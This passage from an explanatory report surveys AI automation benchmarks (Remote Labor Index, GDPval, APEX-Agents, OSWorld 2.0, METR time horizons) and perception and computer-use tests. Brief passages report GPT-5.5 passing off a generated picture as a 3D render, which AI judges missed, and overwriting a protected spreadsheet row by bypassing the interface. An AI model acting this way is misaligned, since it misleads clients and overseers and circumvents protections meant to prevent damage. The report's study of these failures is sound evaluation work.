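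The other two tests use office tasks that experts wrote for the purpose. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares all three tests for Epoch AI. OpenAI built GDPval around 44 occupations that involve much digital work, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to create tasks for AI, and covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. One task is to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law.

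| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Real projects | Expert-written | Expert-written, then made harder for AI |
| Usual output | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Documents and spreadsheets | Text answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Files supplied | Only the necessary ones | Only the necessary ones | Many irrelevant ones too |
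| Judge | People | People | An AI with a list of facts |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The RLI measures the automation rate, which is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Three people judge each project by asking whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and the majority decides. The judges agreed 94% of the time, but spent only 11 minutes on each judgement on average. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex. GDPval's 74% combines the 60% of tasks where judges preferred the AI's work and the 14% where they called it a tie.

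### Scores on the Remote Labor Index

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In the middle of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure was initially 16.1%, which is the number used in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

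The top score has apparently more than doubled since then. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, took these numbers from comparisons Anthropic published on 9 November, so they deserve more caution than the earlier scores. If they are right, the top score doubled about every three months for a year. It can't keep doing so for long, since two more doublings would take it past 100%.

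The automation rate gives small and large projects the same weight. The six projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%, but six projects are too few to show that AI could do only the cheap ones. The Center for AI Safety later found that newer models did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer, so it does not use time horizons, which measure AI by the length of task it can complete. For example, AI still cannot transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but it can finish some coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

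The score also leaves out cost. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every run used the full $150 and 15.8% of projects succeeded, each success would cost about $950 in computing, well above the average project's original cost of $633. The true figure is lower, because the Center set the limit high enough that most runs would finish without reaching it. But the calculation doesn't include the time a client would need to find the few good results among the bad ones.

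Autoflation, the measure of savings used by Mazeika and colleagues, has the same omission. It compares the price of having people do all 240 projects with the price of using AI for the projects it can complete successfully for less and people for the rest. The calculation leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as though the client knew in advance which projects to give to the AI.

### Which projects succeed and which fail

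Mazeika and colleagues give the most detailed account of what AI could do, although it covers only the 2025 models. Most successes were in four areas:

- **Audio:** making sound effects for a retro video game, separating vocals from a music track, and joining voice-overs to intro and outro music.
- **Images:** creating logos and advertisements.
- **Writing and research:** writing reports and collecting data from websites.
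- **Simple programming:** building interactive charts.

The failures were often crude. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew childlike pictures from basic shapes or produced floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches. In one set of architectural images, the house looked different from one view to the next. Some web games worked but looked amateurish. In about 400 evaluations, the judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI's deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. Many agents could not check and fix their own work, especially in architecture, game development and web development, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out.

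The mistakes of 2026 models are subtler. When asked to redesign a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone, Fable 5 produced a much better-looking version than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Its animated advertisement for a tree-care company moved more smoothly and matched the voice-over better than older models' versions. For a bathroom renovation, it produced the most accurate floor plan of the three new models. The Center for AI Safety still judged that a client would reject all three. A model can therefore improve a lot without raising its score, and the score can then jump when many projects become acceptable at about the same time.

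For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed, untextured 3D model, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted that as the render. Someone might not notice the mismatch unless they opened the 3D file.

That kind of deception is hard for an AI judge to catch. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files in real applications and inspected them as a client would, and tuned it to match human judgements of earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from humans. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but badly overrated the newest ones. The Center's explanation is that judging the work requires the same skill with professional software that the AI workers lack. This supports the warning from Catalini and colleagues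 that using AI to check AI can create false confidence. The 41.3% for Fable 5.2 would also be much less impressive if an AI had done the judging.

### How much better scaffolds helped

Part of the improvement since 2025 comes from the software around the models. Brand and Burnham thought the first tests probably understated what the models could do. Agents had one hour for each project, and little of the software they needed was already installed. They worked on Linux computers, which cannot run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable substitutes. Some agents also relied on a separate video generator, whose weaknesses, such as garbled text, showed up in their work.

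The test's developers then extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.8%. A poor set-up was not the main reason for the low scores.

The Center for AI Safety ran GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. It added a tool for seeing the screen, clicking and typing, and supplied more than 30 professional applications. Each project could run for up to 24 hours. The Center also had a second agent review the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. This helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. Even an unreliable reviewer was useful, because the first agent could fix any real fault the reviewer found.

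The public ranking in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* includes no older model retested with the new scaffold, so the increase from 4.2% for Opus 4.6 to 8.3% for Opus 4.8 could come from the model or the scaffold. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used the same scaffold, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but mainly because its tokens cost more, so most of the difference in score probably comes from the model.

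### Newer scores on the office tests

The top score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026, set by Opus 4.6. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%, a gap well within the margins of error of almost five points. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test, since Mercor now uses version 1.1 of the tasks. Brand and Burnham also suspected that the scaffold had lowered the models' scores in February. It made them manage 79 tools, many of which were unfamiliar versions of common programming tools. The models could probably have used the common tools better directly.

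Current AI performance on GDPval is harder to determine. The 74% in February came from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Brand and Burnham thought Opus 4.6 might do better, because it beat another version of GPT-5.2 on an adaptation of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI has since created GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra did, but does not give the overall score needed to tell how often the AI now matches a professional.

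### Why the scores differ so much

Little of the gap comes from different models leading the tests in February (GPT-5.2 Pro on GDPval and Opus 4.6 on the other two). GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI, and its higher reasoning setting on GDPval could hardly explain such a large difference. In both tests, the AI gets everything it needs and can search the web, and people compare its work with a professional's. The tests differ mainly in how long the work takes and what the AI has to produce.

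AI's success seems to depend less on the length of the work than on the kind of output required. Success on the RLI does not fall as projects get longer, and in February models scored lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, even though APEX-Agents tasks are much shorter. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, which language models are good at, while RLI projects require output that looks or sounds right, and models still make many visual errors. Upwork projects also involve many small details, which is partly why a custom arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" took a person 30 hours.

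The gap between the two office tests has several causes. In APEX-Agents, the AI has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients, and it can't search the web. The task writers also used AI to help make the tasks harder, so the test may be harder than ordinary work in those professions. GDPval's tasks are cleaner, and some have become easier with time. About 5% ask for a forecast or analysis from a date that has now passed, such as an outlook for the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model can look up what happened.

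The judging methods also reward different things. An APEX-Agents answer has to contain the right facts. On GDPval, a well-presented report with a wrong number could win if the judge doesn't check the number, and Brand and Burnham say little is known about how judges were kept from relying on appearances. But when Mazeika and colleagues tried lists of requirements for the RLI, they found that a design could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional, so they asked for an overall judgement.

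### Why full marks would not mean automated jobs

In all three tests, the AI receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. It doesn't have to find out what the client wants, suggest a cheaper option or respond when the client changes her mind, so much of the difficult work is done before the test starts. On the RLI, the freelancer who had done the project supplied the brief and the files, and reviewers checked that nothing was missing, so the AI started with more complete information than real clients usually provide.

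The tasks are also separate from the rest of the business. An employee who prepares a price quote may know that the customer paid late last time, or that the company is trying to enter a new market. The tests leave out this background, and removing confidential information from the files may make the tasks even simpler. No task depends on what the AI learned in an earlier one, so a system without long-term memory isn't penalized.

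The RLI covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring and other projects that involve dealing with the client, as well as teamwork, search-engine optimisation (whose results take time to appear) and programming that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser. They acknowledge that an AI with full marks could still be worse than people at work the test leaves out. But they argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been fitted to the test, would probably have the general abilities needed to learn new jobs as they appeared. That is plausible, but showing that an AI can do all current remote work would take a test with much wider coverage.

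Brand and Burnham expect that AI with a perfect score on these tests would change office jobs much as coding agents have changed programming. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning it, handing it to AI and checking the results. Freelancers may be more exposed to automation than employees, because a client who pays for one logo may not need much else from the designer. But the designer also has to find clients and agree with them on what to make.

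### One researcher's attempt to automate his job

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), researcher Anson Ho describes testing AI in early 2026 on three tasks that he or his colleagues had done. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task trying to get AI to do it, then asked himself whether he would use the result.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model of AI automation. The model has more than 40 settings and is difficult to solve numerically. Ho gave Claude Code the academic paper, the original website and descriptions of the graphs he wanted. It quickly produced a working site that looked good, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Economic growth began at 5 to 6% a year, fell to 3% as automation increased, then rose again near full automation, which makes little sense. The site also lacked a feature for comparing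 two sets of assumptions. Ho thought a person familiar with the paper would need several days for the task.

For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho had already published one, so he supplied the idea, the survey questions and the results, and pointed to other articles as examples of style. The first draft had no graphs or links to sources, and it left out some of the survey questions. It also gave no evidence for its explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity. Ho then made about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback. Claude added graphs and links, but it put some labels in the wrong places, and the text was still stilted and inaccurate. Ho decided it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

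The third task, which should have been the easiest, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This tedious work usually takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, clicked on the File menu and then reported that nothing had opened, although Ho could see the menu on the screen. It couldn't select the whole text, so it began copying one block at a time. When Ho restarted it, it scrolled down the page and read the article from screenshots.

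Ho gave up on Claude and tried ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent. Atlas copied the main text to Substack, but it invented the footnotes, left some out and did not use Substack's footnote feature. Its cursor also hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers, and although it did not click, Ho could hardly have left it to work unsupervised.

| Task | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
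|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Writing the article, with two rounds of feedback | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publishing the article | 10%, but very slowly | Mid-2028 |

These are Ho's own forecasts. He expects AI to take longer to learn to write an article than to build the website, although he finds writing the article easier. Good writing is harder to score, and AI companies have more reason to work on programming. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs but only about 350,000 writing jobs, which pay much less. The forecasts are partly guesswork, as Ho admits for the article, and someone with more experience of AI agents might have got better results.

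Ho does not expect to lose his job in 2029 even if all three forecasts are right. If AI learned to prepare good questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for example, the hard part would become understanding a guest's answer and asking a good follow-up. He thinks the bottleneck in a job can keep moving like this for a surprisingly long time, and that people often can't see the next bottleneck until they reach it. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that reduce a job to one task and then predict when AI can do it.

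### What a better test would contain

Epoch AI has since turned Ho's experiment into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. The AI attempts work that Epoch's staff often do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and has to gather background information and use the necessary tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported the trial in which none of six models met the standard for an employee. Both results are useful, but only the second measures automation, because an article that is two-thirds right may save its author no time, as Ho discovered.

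A better test would extend this to many employers and occupations. Ho suggests that economists, lawyers and others try to automate three of their own regular tasks. This would be cheap, but people may be biased when they judge a machine that might replace them, and they would know which work it did. A colleague could judge more fairly by comparing the machine's work with that of a new employee given the same information, without knowing which is which.

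Results also depend on which tasks a test includes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best AI to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for comparing the newest models, but not for measuring how much paid work AI can do. They argue that many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. A test of full automation needs to include those tasks because cost is part of the definition.

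The test should also last longer than one assignment. An AI could spend three months in an ordinary job, with incomplete instructions, a manager it can ask questions, and later tasks that depend on earlier decisions. The employer would record every hour people spent helping it or checking its work, as well as the cost of failed attempts. The AI would have automated the job if it did work as good as an experienced employee's, needed no more help and cost no more.

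## Seeing, hearing and operating software

AI agents failed many Remote Labor Index projects partly because they could not see what was wrong with their own drawings and videos. By late 2026, models had become very good at some kinds of seeing, hearing and operating software, but were still bad at counting.

### How images, sound and video become tokens

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers. In the most common design for images, software cuts a picture into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. A part of the model called the vision encoder turns the patches into the same kind of lists, which also encode each patch's position. The model can then process patches and words together.

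A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 8,100 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Processing that many takes a lot of computation, so developers often shrink the image or merge neighbouring patches, which can destroy small details. If a screenshot shrinks to a third of its width and height, letters that were 18 pixels tall become 6 pixels tall. The model also locates things less exactly, because it has to work out where a thin line or the edge of a button falls within a patch.

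To process sound, software typically splits a recording into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each window. An audio encoder turns these measurements into tokens. Some voice products instead give the model only a transcript, which leaves out tone of voice and most signs that two people were talking at once.

Models usually receive video as a series of still images. At one image a second, a model gets one in every thirty frames of an ordinary video and misses anything that happens between them. Even at that rate, an hour of video takes 900,000 tokens if each image takes 250, which nearly fills a million-token context window. Developers can add more frames or keep more detail in each, but both take more tokens.

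### Seeing without help from knowledge

Many tests of image understanding also test knowledge. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, which leaves little room for higher scores. The paper also cites a finding that models could score 42.9% on MMMU without the pictures, so a model can evidently do well on it by knowing the subject. On BLINK, a test of ordinary vision problems that need no special knowledge, people scored 95.7% and the leading models of 2024 scored far lower.

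*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is meant to test perception alone, using 2,876 questions with short answers, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. It includes a question only if three people independently got it right, the picture alone was enough to answer it, and nobody could work out the answer from the wording. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models, at 65.6%. It did well at telling similar things apart (83.4%) and at reading charts and other structured images (82.5%), but it answered only 27.5% of the counting questions correctly, and no other model did better on those.

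Su and colleagues gave each model three attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which raises the models' scores. But they also removed questions that models already answered reliably, so AI's success rate on everyday visual questions is surely higher than 65.6%. The human score is close to 100% because they left out questions that confused any of the three people.

Comparing one model with the next is more informative, because both answered the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from a few months before Astra, scored 10.7% on counting and 38.3% on recognising things such as colours, actions and relations between objects. Astra scored 27.5% and 66.7%. Reading printed music improved even more. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol 0.19 and Astra 0.84 for copying a string quartet's score, where 1 is a perfect copy. These music results are OpenAI's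 own, but jumps of this size suggest that many visual weaknesses last only until a developer trains on them.

Spatial reasoning has a similar history. GPT-5 had improved a lot on the SPACE test by 2025 but was still below the human average. Khoja and Hiscott also describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. Models did much worse on the larger versions, though people would hardly notice the difference. This suggests that the models had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than solving them. Newer models have nearly mastered the original puzzles, but exact geometry was still hard for them in 2026. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned about half the available credit on tasks that depend on precise layout or shape.

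### Video and live speech

The evidence on video is mixed. The best models of 2025 scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, a test of intuitive physics. However, *ICLWorld* (November 2026) gave agents the rules of a task either in writing or as a video, and the format rarely changed the outcome on computer tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same outcome with both formats on 91% of these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 84%. So the best models can learn office-style procedures from a video almost as well as from written instructions.

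A demonstration video is easier to follow than most footage because it is made to be understood. Someone reviewing a day of security footage has to notice one odd movement in 24 hours. At one frame per second and 250 tokens per frame, that footage comes to almost 22 million tokens, so an AI system would have to decide which parts to examine closely before it knew what it was looking for.

There is less evidence about live speech. Khoja and Hiscott think hearing is easier for models to learn than vision and that the large AI companies haven't made it a priority. They cite Sesame AI, a startup whose voice models were far ahead of those from the leading companies in 2025. They expect better recordings, with accents and emotional sounds clearly labelled, and shorter delays to fix most of the remaining problems. Their argument is reasonable, since a small company would be unlikely to get ahead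 if the problem needed a scientific breakthrough. But Sesame makes voice companions, which talk to one willing person at a time. A hospital receptionist has to understand a frightened caller on a bad line while somebody else talks in the background, and a pleasant voice is not much evidence that a model can do that.

### Why producing is harder than describing

An AI model can describe a chair in twenty words, and thousands of different descriptions would be acceptable. To deliver a 3D model of the chair, it has to specify the position of every corner, including those hidden from view, in a file that opens properly in the client's software. Editing a 3D model is harder still because everything the client did not ask to change has to stay the same.

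Image generators produce a flat picture with no layers, measurements or timeline for the client to adjust. This is true both of models that produce image tokens for a decoder to turn into pixels and of models that send a written description to a separate generator. To make an editable file, an agent has to write code or operate design software, look at the result, and correct what is wrong, so any weakness in its vision also affects its output.

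One task in *OSWorld 2.0* asks for a support bracket in FreeCAD, a design program, based on an engineering drawing. Agents read the dimensions and made something that looked like a bracket, but they lost track of which measurement belonged to which feature, so the part had the wrong shape. In a video-editing task, agents guessed at the edit from a few still frames and lost both the timing of the transitions and the timeline that another editor would need to continue the work.

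*BlenderWorld* (2026) tests whether agents can build 3D scenes from real-world references. GPT-6 Astra averaged 79.9 but met every requirement on only 42.2% of tasks, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 73.0 and met them all on 25.6%. Most of these scenes would still need work before a client could use them. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, so models may do much better when the specification is exact and a program can check the shape.

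### Screenshot, decision, click

An agent that operates a computer as a person does repeats the same few steps:

1. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model chooses an action, such as typing a name or clicking at a point 1,412 pixels across and 87 down.
3. The scaffold performs the action and waits for the screen to respond. *OSWorld 2.0* allows three seconds.
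4. The scaffold takes another screenshot, and the loop continues until the model says it has finished or runs out of steps.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of models for operating software, points out that agents in a web browser can get a page's underlying structure, with its links and buttons listed as text, as well as an image of the screen. In most desktop programs, they get only the image.

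AI models no longer have much trouble finding the right button, which used to be a serious problem. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate controls in screenshots of professional software, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining errors come from the repeated cycle of reading the screen and acting, and from the agent losing track of things over hundreds of steps.

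A hotel-booking task in *OSWorld 2.0* shows a weakness of agents that work from screenshots. A promotional pop-up drifts across the page, and the agent correctly finds its close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. People close such pop-ups easily because they watch the screen while they move the mouse. Quicker decisions should help. One version of NorthCUA picks from a list of possible actions instead of writing out its answer. On web tasks that both versions completed, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as the version that writes out its answer.

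Agents also miss changes that arrive while they are working. In one purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget. Agents kept following the old rules. In a visa application that lacked financial evidence, weaker agents submitted the incomplete form when they could have asked the user for the document. Other agents filed an expense claim without checking that the fields were correct. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from or repairing mistakes.

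Agents forget partly because screenshots fill the context window. If a screenshot takes 2,000 tokens, 300 of them take 600,000, which is most of a large window. Scaffolds therefore tend to drop old screenshots or replace them with summaries, so an employee number that appeared on the fortieth screen may be lost.

### OSWorld 2.0 and its scores

The first *OSWorld* test had 369 short tasks. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model when the test was released completed 12%, according to the benchmark site LLM Stats. By mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a revised version, so the test no longer distinguishes well between good agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly reports that AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, no longer distinguishes well between specialised agents on simple single-app tasks.

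The research group XLANG Lab released *OSWorld 2.0* in June 2026 to replace the original. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. Agents must move between email, banking, team chat and desktop programs, and some tasks include a simulated user they can question. Two people completed every task before the developers accepted it.

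A grading program checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score is the average credit an agent earns on these checkpoints, and full completion is the share of tasks in which it passes every checkpoint. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, independently of the others, would fully complete only a quarter of its tasks. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with a partial score of 54.8% and full completion of 20.6%.

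Full completion matters more for automation than partial completion, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes in an unfinished expense claim. Price matters too. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $350 per task completed, which is more than $200 for each hour the work would have taken a person.

OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, is a partial score and can't be compared directly with 20.6%. OpenAI also used the August release of the test, which changed some tasks and grading, ran only the tasks that work without internet access, and reported the best result at any level of reasoning effort. It is fairer to compare Astra with the other models OpenAI lists for that subset. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5, Astra's main competitor, scored 70.2%, so Astra was only slightly ahead. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes a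 task, compared with 75 for Sol.

OpenAI did not publish a full-completion score for Astra, but another agent's scores give an idea of what it might be. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists a Simular AI agent with a partial score of 73.0% and a full-completion score of 28.25%. The other figures in the table also come from Steel.dev.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran it | Conditions |
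|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The test's developers | June release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not published | 72.6% | OpenAI | August release, offline tasks only |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular AI | Its own agent software |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta | August release, Meta's own scaffold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic | August release, altered tasks and grading |

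Different testers also get somewhat different results for the same model. Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 70.6% in Anthropic's own run and 68.3% in a run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the test. In Snorkel AI's run, it fully completed 31.4% of the tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page avoids some of this confusion by charting only full completion under the public leaderboard's standard limit of 500 steps. The full completion rate has clearly risen since June, probably to between 30% and 40%. A much more precise estimate would require one independent tester to run all the new models on the same tasks.

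Costs are also falling. Simular reports a cost of $15.70 per task, which works out to about $56 per completed task, less than a sixth of the figure for Opus 4.8. That is about $35 for each hour the work would take a person, excluding the cost of checking which tasks the agent actually completed.

In other tests from the autumn, agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. On one set of 14 tasks in *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which covers scientific software, Claude Fable 5.1 passed all 14 and GPT-6 Astra passed 13. In *CLASHarness* (2026), where other agents interfere with the work, Astra passed only 28.7% of tasks, with an average score of 66.8%. Agents seem to cope well with complicated software and badly with situations that change while they are working, both of which are common in offices.

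### Will agents need to read screens at all?

Screens are designed for people, but software can control a program much more efficiently through an application programming interface (API), which lets it call the program's functions directly. If every program had a good API, agents would not need to find buttons or close pop-ups, and much of the computer-use gap would disappear without any improvement in vision.

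Agents already tend to use code, APIs and files instead of the screen when they can. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort on *OSWorld 2.0* to them. It used about 37,000 output tokens per task, a sixth as many as Opus 4.8, but completed fewer tasks. *Agents' Last Exam*, a collection of over a thousand professional tasks, lists graphical software as the main tool for only 34% of its public tasks. Agents may therefore be able to do a lot of office work without using the screen.

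An agent that bypasses a program's visible interface also bypasses its warnings and locked fields, which are often there to stop people from doing damage. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed an approval in another application. Both models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their task runs. A well-designed API would enforce the same rules, but agents that edit files directly don't use one.

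Companies would also have to build these interfaces, and some have little reason to. An old claims system may have no API because its supplier went out of business. A travel site that earns money from advertisements may not want agents to skip them. NorthCUA calls screen control the "last mile" of software automation for this reason. New agents such as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) combine clicking with typed commands.

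Some jobs require seeing what is on the screen. A photo retoucher has to see whether the skin still looks natural, and a page designer has to see whether the headline is too close to the picture. A software tester needs to know that customers can find the payment button, but a test through an API would pass even if the button were white on a white background. Support staff who guide a caller through a settings menu have to understand the caller's screen. Better interfaces could remove most screen reading from bookkeeping and data entry within a few years, but they would remove little of it from these jobs.

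### How close each part is to closing

Models are closest to human level at perceiving still images. They read documents and charts well, and their weakest skills improved a great deal between two successive OpenAI models. At that rate, counting and similar everyday skills could reach human level within a year or two. Progress on live speech and long video is harder to predict because few results compare models with people. The gap will have closed when a model, with one attempt per question, matches a new group of ordinary people on pictures, recordings and live conversations that nobody selected for being easy for people or hard for machines.

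Computer use is further away but improving quickly. The best agents complete perhaps 30 to 40% of tasks that take a person an hour or two. When *OSWorld 2.0* was released, no agent completed any of its longest tasks, which take people nearly three hours or more. Even a perfect score on that test would not be convincing, because its tasks are public and developers can train on similar ones. A convincing result would come from an independent tester using new tasks, including some that change partway through. Agents would have to fully complete as large a share of these tasks as skilled employees do, at a lower total cost, including the cost of failed attempts and checking.

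Producing files such as 3D models, videos and designs will probably take longest to automate. The agent needs accurate vision to check its work and control over files that can contain errors no image shows. Claude Fable 5.2's reported score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index suggests that this gap may be narrowing faster than the failures of early 2026 implied. Showing that it has closed would require a blind test in which professionals open the AI's files in their own software, make the client's next round of changes, and accept the files as often as those from a paid colleague.

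## Working alone for long periods

Agents on *OSWorld 2.0* usually found the right button but lost track of the job over hundreds of steps, which is a failure of autonomy. METR, which estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, publishes the best-known measure of autonomy. By that measure, AI went from four-minute to 16-hour tasks in three years. But on real work inside AI companies, agents manage much shorter tasks, and people often have to step in.

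### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They have about five years of experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates.
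2. An agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

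probability of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault.

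| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first five figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview it doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months.

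Recent progress is more impressive than it looks in the table, because doubling the length of a task adds more difficulty when the task is already long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs and found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. AI took 21 months to progress from 4-minute tasks to 40-minute ones, mostly in the range where extra length adds little difficulty, and only 14 months to progress from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

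The latest figures are also the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. Finding an agent's limit requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. The human times for long tasks are also more often guesses, according to Cotra, who works at METR. She gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

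Small choices in the analysis now change the estimated time horizons considerably. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all the variations tried, so the growth rate is much better established than any single horizon.

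### From even odds to reliable work

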